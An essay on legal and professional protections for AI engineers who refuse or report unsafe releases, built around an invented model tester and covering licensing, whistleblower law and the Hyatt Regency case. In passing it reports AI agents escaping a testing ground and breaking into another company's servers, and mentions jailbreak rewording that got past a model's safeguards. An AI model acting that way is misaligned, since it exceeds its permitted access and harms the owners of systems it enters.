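# Professional bodies, unions and the right of AI engineers to refuse or report unsafe work

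## What an engineer can do when told to release something unsafe

Most people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems are employees. Their company owns the software, and managers decide when it goes on sale. In some older occupations, the employer does not make that kind of decision alone. A medical board can bar a doctor from practice, and a licensed engineer has to approve the design of many public structures. The United States has no such requirement for AI engineers.

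Lawyers, engineers and legislators have proposed licences, ethics codes, unions, elected employee councils and whistleblower laws to give more power to engineers who think a product is dangerous. Each is meant to help engineers refuse work, blow the whistle, or both. Refusal means declining to carry out or approve a piece of work while staying in the job. Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger at work to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An engineer can do one without the other, for example by refusing and telling nobody, or by signing the form and then calling a regulator.

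### Ruth's case

Ruth, an invented engineer, works in San Francisco for a company that trains some of the most capable AI models on the market. She tests each new model for dangerous abilities before release, and she supervises nobody. She has a degree in computer science but no engineering licence. She has belonged to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a membership society, since she was a student. Her company has no union.

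This week Ruth has tested whether a new model can break into a simulated hospital network. The company's internal test plan allows two complete break-ins per hundred attempts with the safeguards on. The model completed eleven, nearly all after a tester had reworded the request to get past the safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. The release is on Friday at nine in the morning, a few days before a rival's, and it requires an approval form signed by an evaluation engineer. On Thursday afternoon her manager writes that she should record the result as a known limitation and approve the form by six, and that the team can repair the safeguards in the next version. If she would rather not, he will ask one of her colleagues. He thinks eleven break-ins prove little about hospitals because the simulated network was much easier to break into than a real one. He could be right, but Ruth has read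 the logs and believes he is wrong.

Her contract has no fixed term. It includes a confidentiality clause that covers test results and a non-disparagement clause that forbids her to criticise the company even after she leaves. She is two years into a four-year grant of shares. The unvested half, which she loses if she leaves for any reason, is worth about $900,000 at the company's last internal price. Even the vested half is hard to sell. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that staff at many leading AI companies can often sell their shares only in sales that the company controls, which gives the company unusual leverage over them. They add that confidentiality agreements deter people even where no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

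The case resembles a hypothetical in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), in which a routine internal evaluation shows that a new model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The company releases it anyway, behind safeguards that employees think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Even with the misrepresentation, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether the company had broken any law, though they wrote before California's law on frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models) took effect. Ruth's company has so far said nothing false to anyone, so her legal position may be weaker.

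So much depends on one employee because the eleven break-ins are recorded only in the company's files. Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who helped to create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. They noted that, in mid-2025, the United States had made almost none of the alternatives compulsory: safety evaluations before release, outside audits and accident reports. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies trade secrecy and copyright as possible legal obstacles to disclosure. Governments cannot easily hire their own experts, because public agencies cannot match pay in the field, which Sharma (2025), a proposal to license AI engineers, puts at close to the high six figures. Outside experts may need the company's invitation to investigate. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers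 in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI brought in the evaluation group METR to investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing ground and broke into another company's servers.

Ruth may still be wrong about the hospitals. She knows a test result, but she may not know what another team has planned for the safeguards. To be useful to her, a protection has to cover people who have good grounds for concern but no proof.

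### What she can do by Friday

Ruth can refuse to sign the form and still turn up for work as usual. This stops the release only if nobody else can approve it. It also leaves everyone outside the team unaware of the break-ins.

She can report inside the company, to a safety committee or the board, but the people there may want the release as much as her manager does. She can also report to an authority with the power to investigate, such as the state attorney general, though an investigation is unlikely by nine on Friday. Going public is quicker but exposes her more, because the confidentiality clause covers the results and even the federal whistleblower bill that Bullock and Arnold favoured would not have protected a disclosure to the media.

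An engineer can also resign, which ends her own part in the work but does not by itself change the model. People who resign over safety therefore tend to want an audience. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him without leaving.

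These steps often follow one another. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers in 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, and at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly (the ranges reflect cases with missing information). These figures probably overstate how often a report ends badly, because an engineer whose manager fixes the fault does not end up on such a list. But the lists also leave out people who gave up after the first rebuff, which biases the figures in the other direction.

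### Duty, right and bare permission

Any of these acts can be a duty, a right or a bare permission. Under a duty, someone punishes Ruth if she does not act, while under a right, someone protects her if she does. A bare permission is weaker than either because no rule forbids the act, but no rule protects her from her employer's response.

A duty to refuse unsafe work, without a right to refuse it, would leave Ruth worse off than no duty at all, because a public board could end her career for signing and her employer could dismiss her for not signing. A right without a duty would leave the decision to her conscience and, if she refused, to the conscience of the next colleague her manager asked. The professions that Sharma cites as models have some of both. They allow members to turn down work on moral grounds and sometimes require them to, as when the American Medical Association prohibits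 doctors from assisting in torture.

Whether Ruth has a *moral* duty to speak up is a further question. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison, and asks whether whistleblowing is therefore beyond the call of duty. If it is beyond duty because of what the whistleblower could lose, then legal protection makes Ruth's silence harder to excuse by reducing what she could lose.

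Ruth currently stands to lose a great deal because she is an at-will employee. Under at-will employment, the default rule in the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. In California, the rule is based on the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), which lets either side end a job of no specified term by giving notice to the other. The rule formally treats both sides alike, since Ruth can also quit without giving a reason, but she would lose $900,000 by quitting, while the company would lose one engineer.

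Ruth may refuse to approve the form, but the default rule lets the company dismiss her for leaving it blank. Her protection therefore depends on the exceptions to that rule. Some statutes forbid retaliation for particular kinds of report. Courts have also created a public-policy exception, which bars employers from dismissing even at-will workers for reasons that offend established public policy. These exceptions have some force. The California Chamber of Commerce's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* warns employers that at-will status alone is no defence against most claims of wrongful termination or retaliation.

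But an exception that depends on the employer's reason can lead to disputes over what that reason was. Chan reported one in October 2026, when OpenAI and three safety researchers it had dismissed posted incompatible accounts of why they had lost their jobs. Ruth is also at a disadvantage because she works in the private sector. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and private companies build most of the large models.

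### Who could stand behind her

Four kinds of body might change Ruth's position, and people outside the field often run them together.

A professional society, such as the IEEE, is a voluntary membership body that can write a code of ethics and discipline or expel members, but it does not control who may work. A licensing board is a public authority that decides who may practise a profession and can take the licence away. A licensed engineer certifies a design with a personal seal and answers to the board for it. A union is an organisation of employees that bargains with the employer, and its contract can replace employment at will with a rule that the company needs good cause to dismiss anyone. A works council, common in parts of Europe, is a body that a firm's employees elect. It has a legal right to be informed and consulted, and to veto decisions on some matters.

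Professional societies and licensing boards can discipline the engineer, while unions and works councils can constrain the employer. The IEEE could expel Ruth for signing off on the release, but it could not make the company keep her if she refused. A union could make the company keep her, but it could not expel her for signing.

The main argument for professional bodies is that they turn one engineer's objection into a standard shared by all engineers. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, base this argument on what happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Robert Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters. His engineers had unanimously advised against the launch, because cold weather seemed to weaken the rings that sealed the boosters' joints.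 The Space Center would not launch without Thiokol's approval, and the colleague responsible for signing it would do so only if Lund agreed. Lund at first refused, but changed his mind after his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer.

Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that without a shared code, an engineer in Lund's position can object only "personally". The employer may treat the objection as a private defect, much like a tendency to make errors, and replace him with an engineer who lacks it. If putting public safety first is part of being an engineer, the replacement will object too, and the employer gains nothing by the switch. Every engineer therefore has a reason to want the rule, and none can claim an exemption he would refuse his colleagues. Luegenbiehl and Davis add that the code has no practical force unless engineers generally follow it.

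That condition is hard to meet. Suppose ten people at Ruth's company could approve the form, and each would refuse with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so her manager would get a signature roughly two times in three. For him to fail nine times in ten, each person would have to refuse with a probability of about 99%. This calculation somewhat understates the effect of codes, because engineers who share one would not decide independently, and a manager who has already been refused four times would have to justify asking a fifth person. Still, persuading most engineers is not enough. It may be easier to cut the number of people who can sign. With only two, each still refusing with a probability of 90%, the chance that both refuse is 81%.

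The main doubt about professional bodies is that the employer can find someone else to sign. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that engineering societies generally did not enforce their codes, that a member who broke one was unlikely to face even a formal censure, and that most engineers held no licence to lose. The Challenger case is in one respect worse for their argument than they allow, because Thiokol did not have to look for another engineer. Lund had a veto, a professional standard and the unanimous support of his staff, and he gave way within the evening. It seems he would have faced no penalty for approving the launch and could not count on protection if he refused.

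Sharma offers medicine as the counterexample. A hospital cannot order a physician to see twice as many patients a day if that would mean malpractice. Asking another physician would not help the hospital, because that physician would face the same liability, so the safeguard does not depend on most doctors being brave.

### Five questions for any protection

Whether a code, a contract or a statute would do anything for Ruth on Thursday afternoon depends on the answers to five questions.

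1. Whom does it cover? Outside testers find many of the faults in AI models, and the federal bills that Sayidali and colleagues examined in August 2026 left out those whom the company does not pay.
2. What triggers it? A rule may require a breach of the law, or only a serious danger. The difference could decide Ruth's case, and it was a central complaint in the 2024 open letter from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
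3. To whom may she speak or object? Her manager, a regulator and a newspaper are very different listeners.
4. Who enforces it? It could be a court, a public agency, a union, a professional tribunal or the company itself.
5. What is the remedy? Getting her job back is worth less to Ruth if the shares do not come with it, and Sayidali and colleagues found it unclear whether the bills would treat the loss of equity as retaliation.

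*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Microsoft's published safety framework that lets employees report concerns about the framework, or about the company's AI governance more broadly, through its existing reporting channels. Employees can report anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The policy is broad, and a Microsoft engineer in Ruth's position could use it without showing that anyone had broken a law. But she would be reporting to her employer, which would also be responsible, in the first instance, for enforcing the promise of protection. If Microsoft broke that promise, she would have to seek a remedy under her contract or the general law.

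## How an engineering licence creates a duty to refuse

A licensed engineer answers to a licensing board as well as to her employer. The board can punish her for approving dangerous work even if her employer told her to approve it, so a manager who presses her to sign off on such work is asking her to risk her career.

### From statute to seal

State and territorial boards license engineers in the United States, each under its own statute. The boards all belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which drafts a template for those statutes, the *Model Law* (2023). The template has no legal force until a legislature adopts it, and states depart from it in places, but it is a good guide to how the system works.

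The statute first defines the practice of engineering, which in the template is any service or creative work that requires engineering education, training and experience and could affect the health, safety or welfare of the public. The definition includes the design of products, machines and systems as well as buildings, so as worded it could include the safeguards on an AI model. Anyone who practises without a licence or an exemption risks a fine and a criminal conviction.

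The board then decides whom to admit. A typical candidate earns an engineering degree, passes an exam on the fundamentals, gains experience and passes a second exam on practice in one branch of engineering. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023), which fill in the details of the template, also require references from licensed engineers who know the candidate's work.

A licensed engineer can take responsible charge of a project, which means "direct control and personal supervision" of the engineering. *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023), from California's Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists, requires the engineer in responsible charge to make, or review and approve, the decisions that could create a hazard to life. These can include choosing test methods and evaluating test results. She must also understand the project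 well enough to answer detailed questions from other competent engineers in her branch.

A licensed engineer stamps the finished documents with her seal, which carries her name and licence number. In California, for example, BPELSG's *Professional Engineers Act* (2025) requires a seal on every civil engineering plan that goes out for construction. An engineer who seals work that she neither prepared nor supervised can lose her licence, even if the design is sound.

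Anyone may file a written complaint against a licensed engineer. If the board finds that the complaint warrants charges and cannot settle them informally, it holds a hearing, where the engineer can bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. A majority of the board can then reprimand or fine her, put her on probation, or suspend or revoke her licence. She can appeal to a court. Under the template, working as an employee does not relieve her of responsibility for her engineering.

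### When a manager overrules the engineer

The *Model Rules* forbid an engineer to sign or seal a document unless it meets accepted engineering standards and safeguards the public. An engineer who thinks a design is dangerous must therefore refuse to approve it. If someone overrules her professional judgement and this endangers the public, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate", so complaining to her manager is not enough. The usual duty to keep the employer's information confidential does not apply where the law or the rules require disclosure.

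However, the rule sets no deadline and leaves the engineer to work out which authority is appropriate. It might be the local building department for a bridge, but the choice is much less obvious for an AI model that can break into hospital networks.

State rules also differ. Texas has perhaps the clearest duty to refuse. Under *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 137.55*, engineers must not perform any engineering function that, by generally accepted engineering standards, is reasonably likely to endanger the public. This covers doing the work as well as sealing it. In North Carolina, an overruled engineer must warn regulators as well as her employer, according to *Ethics Program* (2026), a training course from the state's transport department (NCDOT). In Colorado, she must notify her employer or client "and/or" another authority, according to the text on Justia, so telling the employer may be enough.

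Maryland requires the least. Under *Responsibility to the Public*, in the Code of Maryland Regulations, an overruled engineer must tell her employer or client about the possible consequences. Ruth's manager already knows about the eleven break-ins, so a licensed engineer in her place could probably meet that part of the rule by sending him one more email.

California, where Ruth works, has a code of professional conduct, also available from Justia, that lists exceptions to the duty of confidentiality but has no clause about overruled engineers. One exception allows a licensed engineer to disclose a possible threat to the public that she discovers within her own field. The code permits this disclosure but does not forbid her employer to dismiss her for it. It also limits its use to "the sole purpose" of investigating complaints to the board, which could make it hard to rely on in a dispute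 with an employer.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. G.C.E. International had done the structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, had sealed the structural drawings, and his employee Daniel Duncan had run the project. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), the appeal court's opinion in their disciplinary case, describes how the two men came to approve an unsafe walkway design.

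In the original design, steel rods hung from the roof and ran through the fourth-floor walkway down to the second-floor walkway directly below it. The rods supported each walkway separately. Havens Steel, which made the steelwork, had trouble fabricating this design and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and one to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. The connections between the upper walkway and its rods then had to carry the weight of both walkways. Even in the original design, those connections had only 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required. The change roughly doubled their load, which left them with 31% of the required capacity.

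Duncan approved the change and assured the architect that it was safe, without doing the calculations to check. When a technician asked him about it, he replied that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". He later testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections, but Havens had read his drawings as showing connections that Duncan had already designed.

After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner and architect had the firm recheck the whole atrium for an extra fee, which gave the engineers a chance to catch the mistake. They reported that the walkways were satisfactory, although they had checked only the roof steel.

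Missouri's board filed its complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both men guilty of gross negligence, and the board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate to practise. The appeal court upheld all three revocations in 1988, but it threw out one misconduct finding against Gillum, about the atrium recheck, because the complaint had not included that charge.

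Gillum mainly argued that he could not be held responsible for drawings by another company's staff, because he had no authority over them. He and Duncan added that engineers customarily left such connections to the steel fabricator. The court rejected both arguments. Under Missouri law at the time, an engineer who put his seal on any of the plans was responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none, and his firm had contracted to provide all the structural engineering. He was therefore responsible for the whole structural design, including Duncan's mistakes and the drawings from Havens, and he could not delegate that responsibility. Smith wrote that neither custom nor "'bottom line' necessity" could change it.

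The rule may be less strict now because *Personal seal, how used*, in the Missouri Revised Statutes, allows but does not require an engineer to attach such a disclaimer. A court today might therefore give less weight to its absence.

Smith also held that Duncan and Gillum could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen. The commission had defined gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", and the two engineers had shown that indifference when they approved the design. Smith added that the care an engineer owes rises in proportion to the harm the design could do. If Ruth's work came under the same law, she could not defend her signature by saying that nobody had yet attacked a hospital.

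The case is strong evidence that a board can punish engineers who approve unsafe work. It is much weaker evidence about engineers who want to refuse, because nobody had overruled Duncan or Gillum. They could have said no to Havens and apparently saw no reason to. The discipline also came years after the deaths, so it could protect the public only by removing two engineers from practice and deterring others.

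The commission could also compare the connections with a public standard, the building code, and find that they fell far short. Ruth has only her company's internal limit, which the company could raise before Friday. AI has few "accepted engineering standards", so a duty that depends on them is hard to enforce.

### The industrial exemption

The Havens employees who proposed the new rods did not need licences. Missouri exempted manufacturers' full-time employees who did engineering on their employer's own products, and the court thought this exemption covered a steel fabricator's staff. The judges gave this as one reason for holding Gillum responsible. They found it inconceivable that the legislature had meant to excuse licensed engineers from answering for decisions made by people no board could discipline.

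Many states have a version of this rule, known as the industrial exemption. Under California's broad version, *Business and Professions Code section 6747*, the licensing law does not apply to engineering that an industrial corporation or its employees do in connection with its own products, systems or services. The exemption covers research and development companies as well as manufacturers, mines and public utilities, and it treats consultants and temporary staff as employees. Civil engineering is the one exception, so a company still needs a licensed engineer to design a bridge for its own site.

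Exemptions like this help explain why, as Luegenbiehl and Davis conceded, most American engineers have no licence. A structural engineer usually needs one because she sells her services to clients and the public will use the building, but an engineer who designs a car, a phone or an AI model for the company that sells it usually does not need one.

Reasonable arguments support the exemption. A manufacturer may have to pay for the harm its products cause, which gives it a reason to check them, and a large product can involve thousands of engineering decisions, too many for one person to supervise. But the exemption removes the seal where a refusal would be most useful, because the engineer's employer profits from an early release and no outside client has asked for her independent judgement.

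Zana Raybon, executive director of the Florida Board of Professional Engineers, points out that AI tools can now calculate the loads on a structure, but under Florida law only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for the engineering. If a model gets a load wrong and the engineer seals the drawing, the board can take action against her, but the people who built and tested the model may have no licence to revoke.

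### Why software engineers stayed outside

Repealing the industrial exemption would not by itself bring Ruth into the licensing system. In California, only civil, electrical and mechanical engineers need a licence to practise. For other branches, such as chemical or nuclear engineering, the law restricts who may use the title. The rules of the state licensing board, BPELSG, list sixteen branches of professional engineering, and software is not one of them. The board did not change those rules in 2025, according to its *2026 Laws*.

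Some engineers had tried to extend licensing to software. Texas was the first state to license software engineers, and its board later helped develop a national exam with the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and two bodies within the IEEE. Other computing professionals opposed licensing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another large membership society, pulled out of joint work with the IEEE's Computer Society on the foundations of the profession. The ACM considered licensing premature and doubted that licensing would make software more reliable.

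NCEES first offered the software exam in 2013. It reported that only 81 candidates had taken the exam, over five sittings, by the time it announced the exam's end in 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In April 2017, the software exam had 15, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering (NSPE, 2018). The last sitting was in April 2019.

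One obstacle was the exam on the fundamentals of engineering, which candidates had to pass first. IEEE-USA InSight noted that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. Those who could pass it could still take the exam in electrical and computer engineering instead, which covers some software design.

Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, gave NSPE a more basic reason. He said it was "tough to get people to take the exam" if the boards were not regulating software engineering. Civil engineers take a hard exam because they cannot seal plans without a licence, but software engineers did not need the credential for their work.

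The figure of 81 candidates is therefore weak evidence about whether compulsory licensing would work for software, because almost nobody would take the civil engineering exam either if unlicensed people could design bridges. It does suggest that too few engineers will hold a licence for it to matter unless a legislature requires one. Any proposal to license AI engineers has to deal with that problem.

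### Alberta and the title "software engineer"

Canada looks more promising for such a requirement because its provinces regulate both the practice of engineering and the use of the title "engineer". Alberta's regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), licenses individuals and requires companies that provide engineering services to hold a permit.

APEGA tried to apply these rules to the technology industry by asking a court for an injunction to stop two companies, Jobber and the image library iStock, from using the title "software engineer" without licences. Technology companies had complained for years that the regulator was overreaching and making it harder to fill jobs, according to The Logic's *Alberta to exempt software engineers from regulatory oversight, ending long-standing conflict* (2023).

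On 6 November 2023, the provincial government sided with the companies by introducing a bill to exempt the title. Three days later, Justice John Little also ruled in their favour, dismissing APEGA's application. iNFOnews' *Engineers Canada wants Alberta to reconsider change to rules around 'engineer' title* reported that he found "no property in the title 'software engineer'" when the people using it did not suggest to the public that they held a licence. He also saw no clear breach of the law that might harm the public and so justify an injunction.

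The bill became law that December. APEGA appealed anyway because it feared the judgment would weaken protection of the word "engineer" outside the technology industry, Global News reported. In 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the new law had made the appeal moot (APEGA, 2024).

The new law lifted the restriction on the title but left the rules on practice in place. APEGA's *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* (2023) stresses that anyone who practises engineering in the technology industry still needs a licence. In principle, this requirement is what matters for safety, because a duty to refuse attaches to the work, not the job title. But its reach depends on what counts as engineering. Mondaq's *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation*, a summary for lawyers, interprets Little's decision as holding that technology employees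 who use the title are not practising engineering. If that interpretation is right, the licence requirement may cover very few of them.

Alberta's experience also suggests that it is hard for one province or state to license software engineers alone. Global News' *Engineers Canada urges Alberta to reconsider change to rules around engineer title* quotes a prediction, from a statement in favour of the bill, that the change would make Alberta the most attractive place in Canada to recruit technology workers. If only California had a licensing law, Ruth's company could make a similar argument in Sacramento, or move the job of approving models to another state.

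### A duty to the board

A licensed engineer owes a duty to her licensing board, but the licence alone gives her no right against her employer. The board's sanctions all concern licences and money owed to the board. It can take away the licence of an engineer who seals an unsafe design, but it cannot order a company to rehire an engineer who was fired for refusing to seal one, or to pay her lost wages.

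The duty can still help an engineer who refuses, though indirectly, because it also binds her replacement. In California, an engineer who takes over a project must exercise the same control over the engineering decisions and accept responsibility for them, so he cannot lawfully seal documents he has only just seen. Checking them takes time, and if he finds the same fault, he has the same reason to refuse. Sharma makes this argument about doctors.

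Firms that sell engineering services can also lose their right to practise. NCEES's rules of conduct bind any firm that a board has authorised, and G.C.E. lost its certificate when its two engineers lost their licences. Such a firm therefore has its own reason to listen when an engineer objects. But the *Model Law* does not require a certificate from a firm that does engineering only for itself, so much of the gap created by the industrial exemption remains. An engineer whose employer dismisses her for obeying the board has to turn to the courts, where some have argued that board rules express a public policy that employers may not punish people for following.

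The licensing system currently does nothing for Ruth. Her branch of engineering has no licence, her employer's work falls under the industrial exemption, and her approval form needs only a signature. If the law required a seal on the form, her manager would have trouble finding a colleague who could review the tests properly and take responsibility for them by six o'clock. That might delay Friday's release, but the company could still dismiss her the following week, and the licensing board could not restore her job or unvested shares.

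## Proposals to license AI engineers

Almost nobody took the licensing exam for software engineers, because no law required them to hold a licence. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that the federal government should require a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products, and that a board should be able to revoke it.

She thinks harmful AI comes from bad engineering, by people who either do not know how to build better systems or have employers who tell them not to. She opens with the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients and predict the spread of the disease. One review she cites examined 62 models and found none fit for clinical use. Some developers had built, tested and released their tools within four weeks, and hospitals were already using them.

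### What the licence would involve

States issue most professional licences in the United States, but Sharma prefers a federal board because AI products cross borders easily. Pilots and nuclear reactor operators already hold federal licences. Lay people would sit on the board alongside engineers, to represent the public.

The board would first have to decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma is sure that training a model counts, but she leaves open whether compiling the training data or testing the model does. Ruth only tests models, so she would need a licence only if the board counted testing.

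Candidates would have to study at accredited universities, where safety and ethics would be compulsory, and demonstrate their competence. The board and professional associations would then write binding technical and ethical standards. Sharma considers the existing AI codes and guidelines threadbare. She contrasts them with the American Psychiatric Association's manual for diagnosing mental disorders, which thousands of experts developed over six years through literature reviews, field tests and public comment.

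Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards, and a tribunal could censure her, fine her, restrict her to certain work or revoke her licence. Sharma adds that whoever gives final approval to an engineering decision should answer for all the work behind it, from the choice of data to the adversarial testing. She takes this idea from the Hyatt Regency case.

People harmed by a product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had no contract with her, and she could not use a contract to escape liability. In return, courts would judge her by "customary care", the practices her profession accepts. A jury in a malpractice case can ask only whether the defendant followed the custom, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it may decide that a whole industry's custom is careless. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as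 hospitals do, which would give them a reason not to push engineers into risky decisions.

The licence would belong to the engineer and go with her if she changed jobs. Sharma prefers this to licensing companies or models, which she thinks would concentrate talent in the largest firms. A licensed engineer could leave and show her credentials to investors. An engineer who can easily find other work also risks less by refusing an order, although a portable licence would not let her keep her unvested shares if she left.

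### How a licence could support a refusal

Sharma argues that licensing would limit what companies could get engineers to do, though she does not expect companies to change their motives. The profession would adopt a standard forbidding a certain act. An engineer who performed the act anyway would risk her licence and a lawsuit, and her employer could not waive either penalty. Because the law would reserve the work for licence holders, the employer could not pass it to someone with no licence to lose. Replacing her would achieve little, since any licensed replacement would face the same penalties. If ordering the act would also expose the company to liability, managers might never give the order.

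Sharma uses this to explain why a hospital cannot make a physician see twice as many patients when that would compromise their care. Her AI example is open-sourcing, which means publishing a model for anyone to download and modify. If AI engineers concluded that open-sourcing highly capable models was against the public interest and prohibited it, Meta could not force its employees to do it.

The argument depends on that "if". AI engineers disagree about open-sourcing, and customary care protects people on both sides of a professional disagreement. Sharma presents this as an advantage, because an engineer who holds a minority view does not commit malpractice as long as responsible authorities support it. But the same rule would protect a colleague who signs after Ruth has refused. Her manager's theory is that the simulated network was unrealistically easy to break into, and he needs only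 one qualified engineer who can respectably share it. A licence therefore stops him from replacing her only where the profession has adopted a definite prohibition, and does much less where most engineers merely tend to agree with her.

Nor does anything in the argument stop a company from dismissing an engineer who refuses. It only makes the dismissal less useful.

Sharma also wants professional rules to make companies less secretive. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical knowledge from colleagues for personal gain, and she thinks AI companies should have to share information about serious risks. Such a rule would give Ruth a professional reason to tell engineers elsewhere about the eleven break-ins, though it would not by itself cancel the confidentiality clause in her contract.

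### The engineers' society

NSPE, the society of licensed engineers that helped develop the software exam, took a similar position before Sharma's article appeared. In its original statement, NSPE (2023) said that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the licensing standards for professional engineers.

NSPE's current statement adds people who deploy such systems. It also calls for explainable systems and environmental responsibility, and it refers to licensing "AI engineers" where the earlier text had only "engineers". Adding deployment seems to matter for Ruth, whose form is about a release, but the paragraph on licensure lists only those who consult on, design, develop or oversee AI. An engineer who approves a release probably oversees the system, but the wording is open to dispute.

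The phrase "direct impact" is a bigger problem because, read narrowly, NSPE's policy would cover the firm that installs an AI system in a hospital but not the company that trained the model. A model that steers a car affects public safety directly, whereas a general-purpose model that helps a criminal break into a hospital network affects patients only through the criminal's actions.

NSPE has given federal agencies more specific advice. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, that a licensed engineer or "duly certified" person should have authority to approve or reject an AI project, according to NSPE's summary of its comments. NSPE also reports telling the White House budget office that an outside party should verify AI systems, with a professional engineer in responsible charge of evaluating the risks. Both recommendations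 would create work for NSPE's members, but they are more useful than the general statement because they specify who decides.

### Liability without a licence

Sharma wants AI engineers to be both licensed and liable for malpractice. Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies software safety, thinks courts could hold them liable for malpractice even if they were not licensed.

Choi's *Software as a Profession* (2020) began with conventional programmers. Choi treats professional status as a form of deference, not as the higher duty of care that people usually assume it to be. Doctors lose patients and lawyers lose trials even when they do everything right, and a jury judging with hindsight would condemn too many of them. He would therefore give professional status to work that meets three conditions: some bad outcomes are inevitable, they result from real uncertainty in the field, and society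 cannot do without the work. He thinks software development meets all three.

Choi reported in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (Communications of the ACM) that every court to consider the question had refused to treat software developers as professionals. In the leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), the court listed the marks of a profession, including a licence, long formal training and a system of discipline. Sharma concludes that AI engineers need a licence before courts will apply a standard of care based on professional custom to them. Choi thinks the list is a mistake, because courts created malpractice law when education and ethics in medicine and law were poorly developed.

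Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, was more doubtful about people who build AI models. A conventional programmer writes each line of code for a purpose, whereas an AI modeller chooses a structure, some settings and the training data, and an algorithm then generates the model. Choi argued that this left less to individual judgement and made errors easier to measure, so experts might come to agree on standards. He also thought that society did not yet depend on AI as it depends on software, which is probably less true now. For now, he favoured strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was, and Jotwell's reviewer agreed. In the longer term, he proposed that courts apply ordinary negligence where experts agree and customary care where they do not.

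Sharma replies that the field's youth and lack of consensus are reasons to professionalise it, because doing so would force it to mature. This answers only part of Choi's argument. He favours the professional standard where practitioners disagree, and he expects AI experts to agree more easily than software developers. He has since moved closer to Sharma's position. His *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (September 2024) called customary care arguably the better fit for AI, because practices were still changing fast, though he still doubted that this standard required a licence.

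The threat of a lawsuit probably wouldn't help Ruth much in refusing by Friday. Malpractice is a kind of negligence, and negligence law requires an injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not committed negligence. Ruth's signature could likewise lead to a malpractice claim only after someone had been hurt. The victim would then have to show that the hacker's use of the model was foreseeable, though courts have sometimes accepted that argument about hijacked technology.

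Professional status would still widen the range of possible claims. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that tort law does not generally make developers pay for economic injuries from bad code, and Choi points out that the usual bar on purely economic claims does not apply to malpractice. But the insurance that engineers would need did not exist when Choi wrote. If the law still treats AI engineers as ordinary employees, their employers share liability for their negligence and have good reason to insure and defend them. Ruth's company would then have a reason to listen to her, though she would have less personal reason to refuse unsafe work.

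A licensing board can discipline an engineer for unsafe work without waiting for the injury that a damages claim usually requires. Missouri's judges held that the Hyatt engineers could have lost their licences even if the walkways had not collapsed. Discipline is therefore a better way than damages to influence decisions about releasing an AI system.

### Feasibility and the closed shop

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) expressed "mixed feelings" about Sharma's proposal. He saw the appeal of licensing, but it had never seemed feasible to him and he was not sure that had changed.

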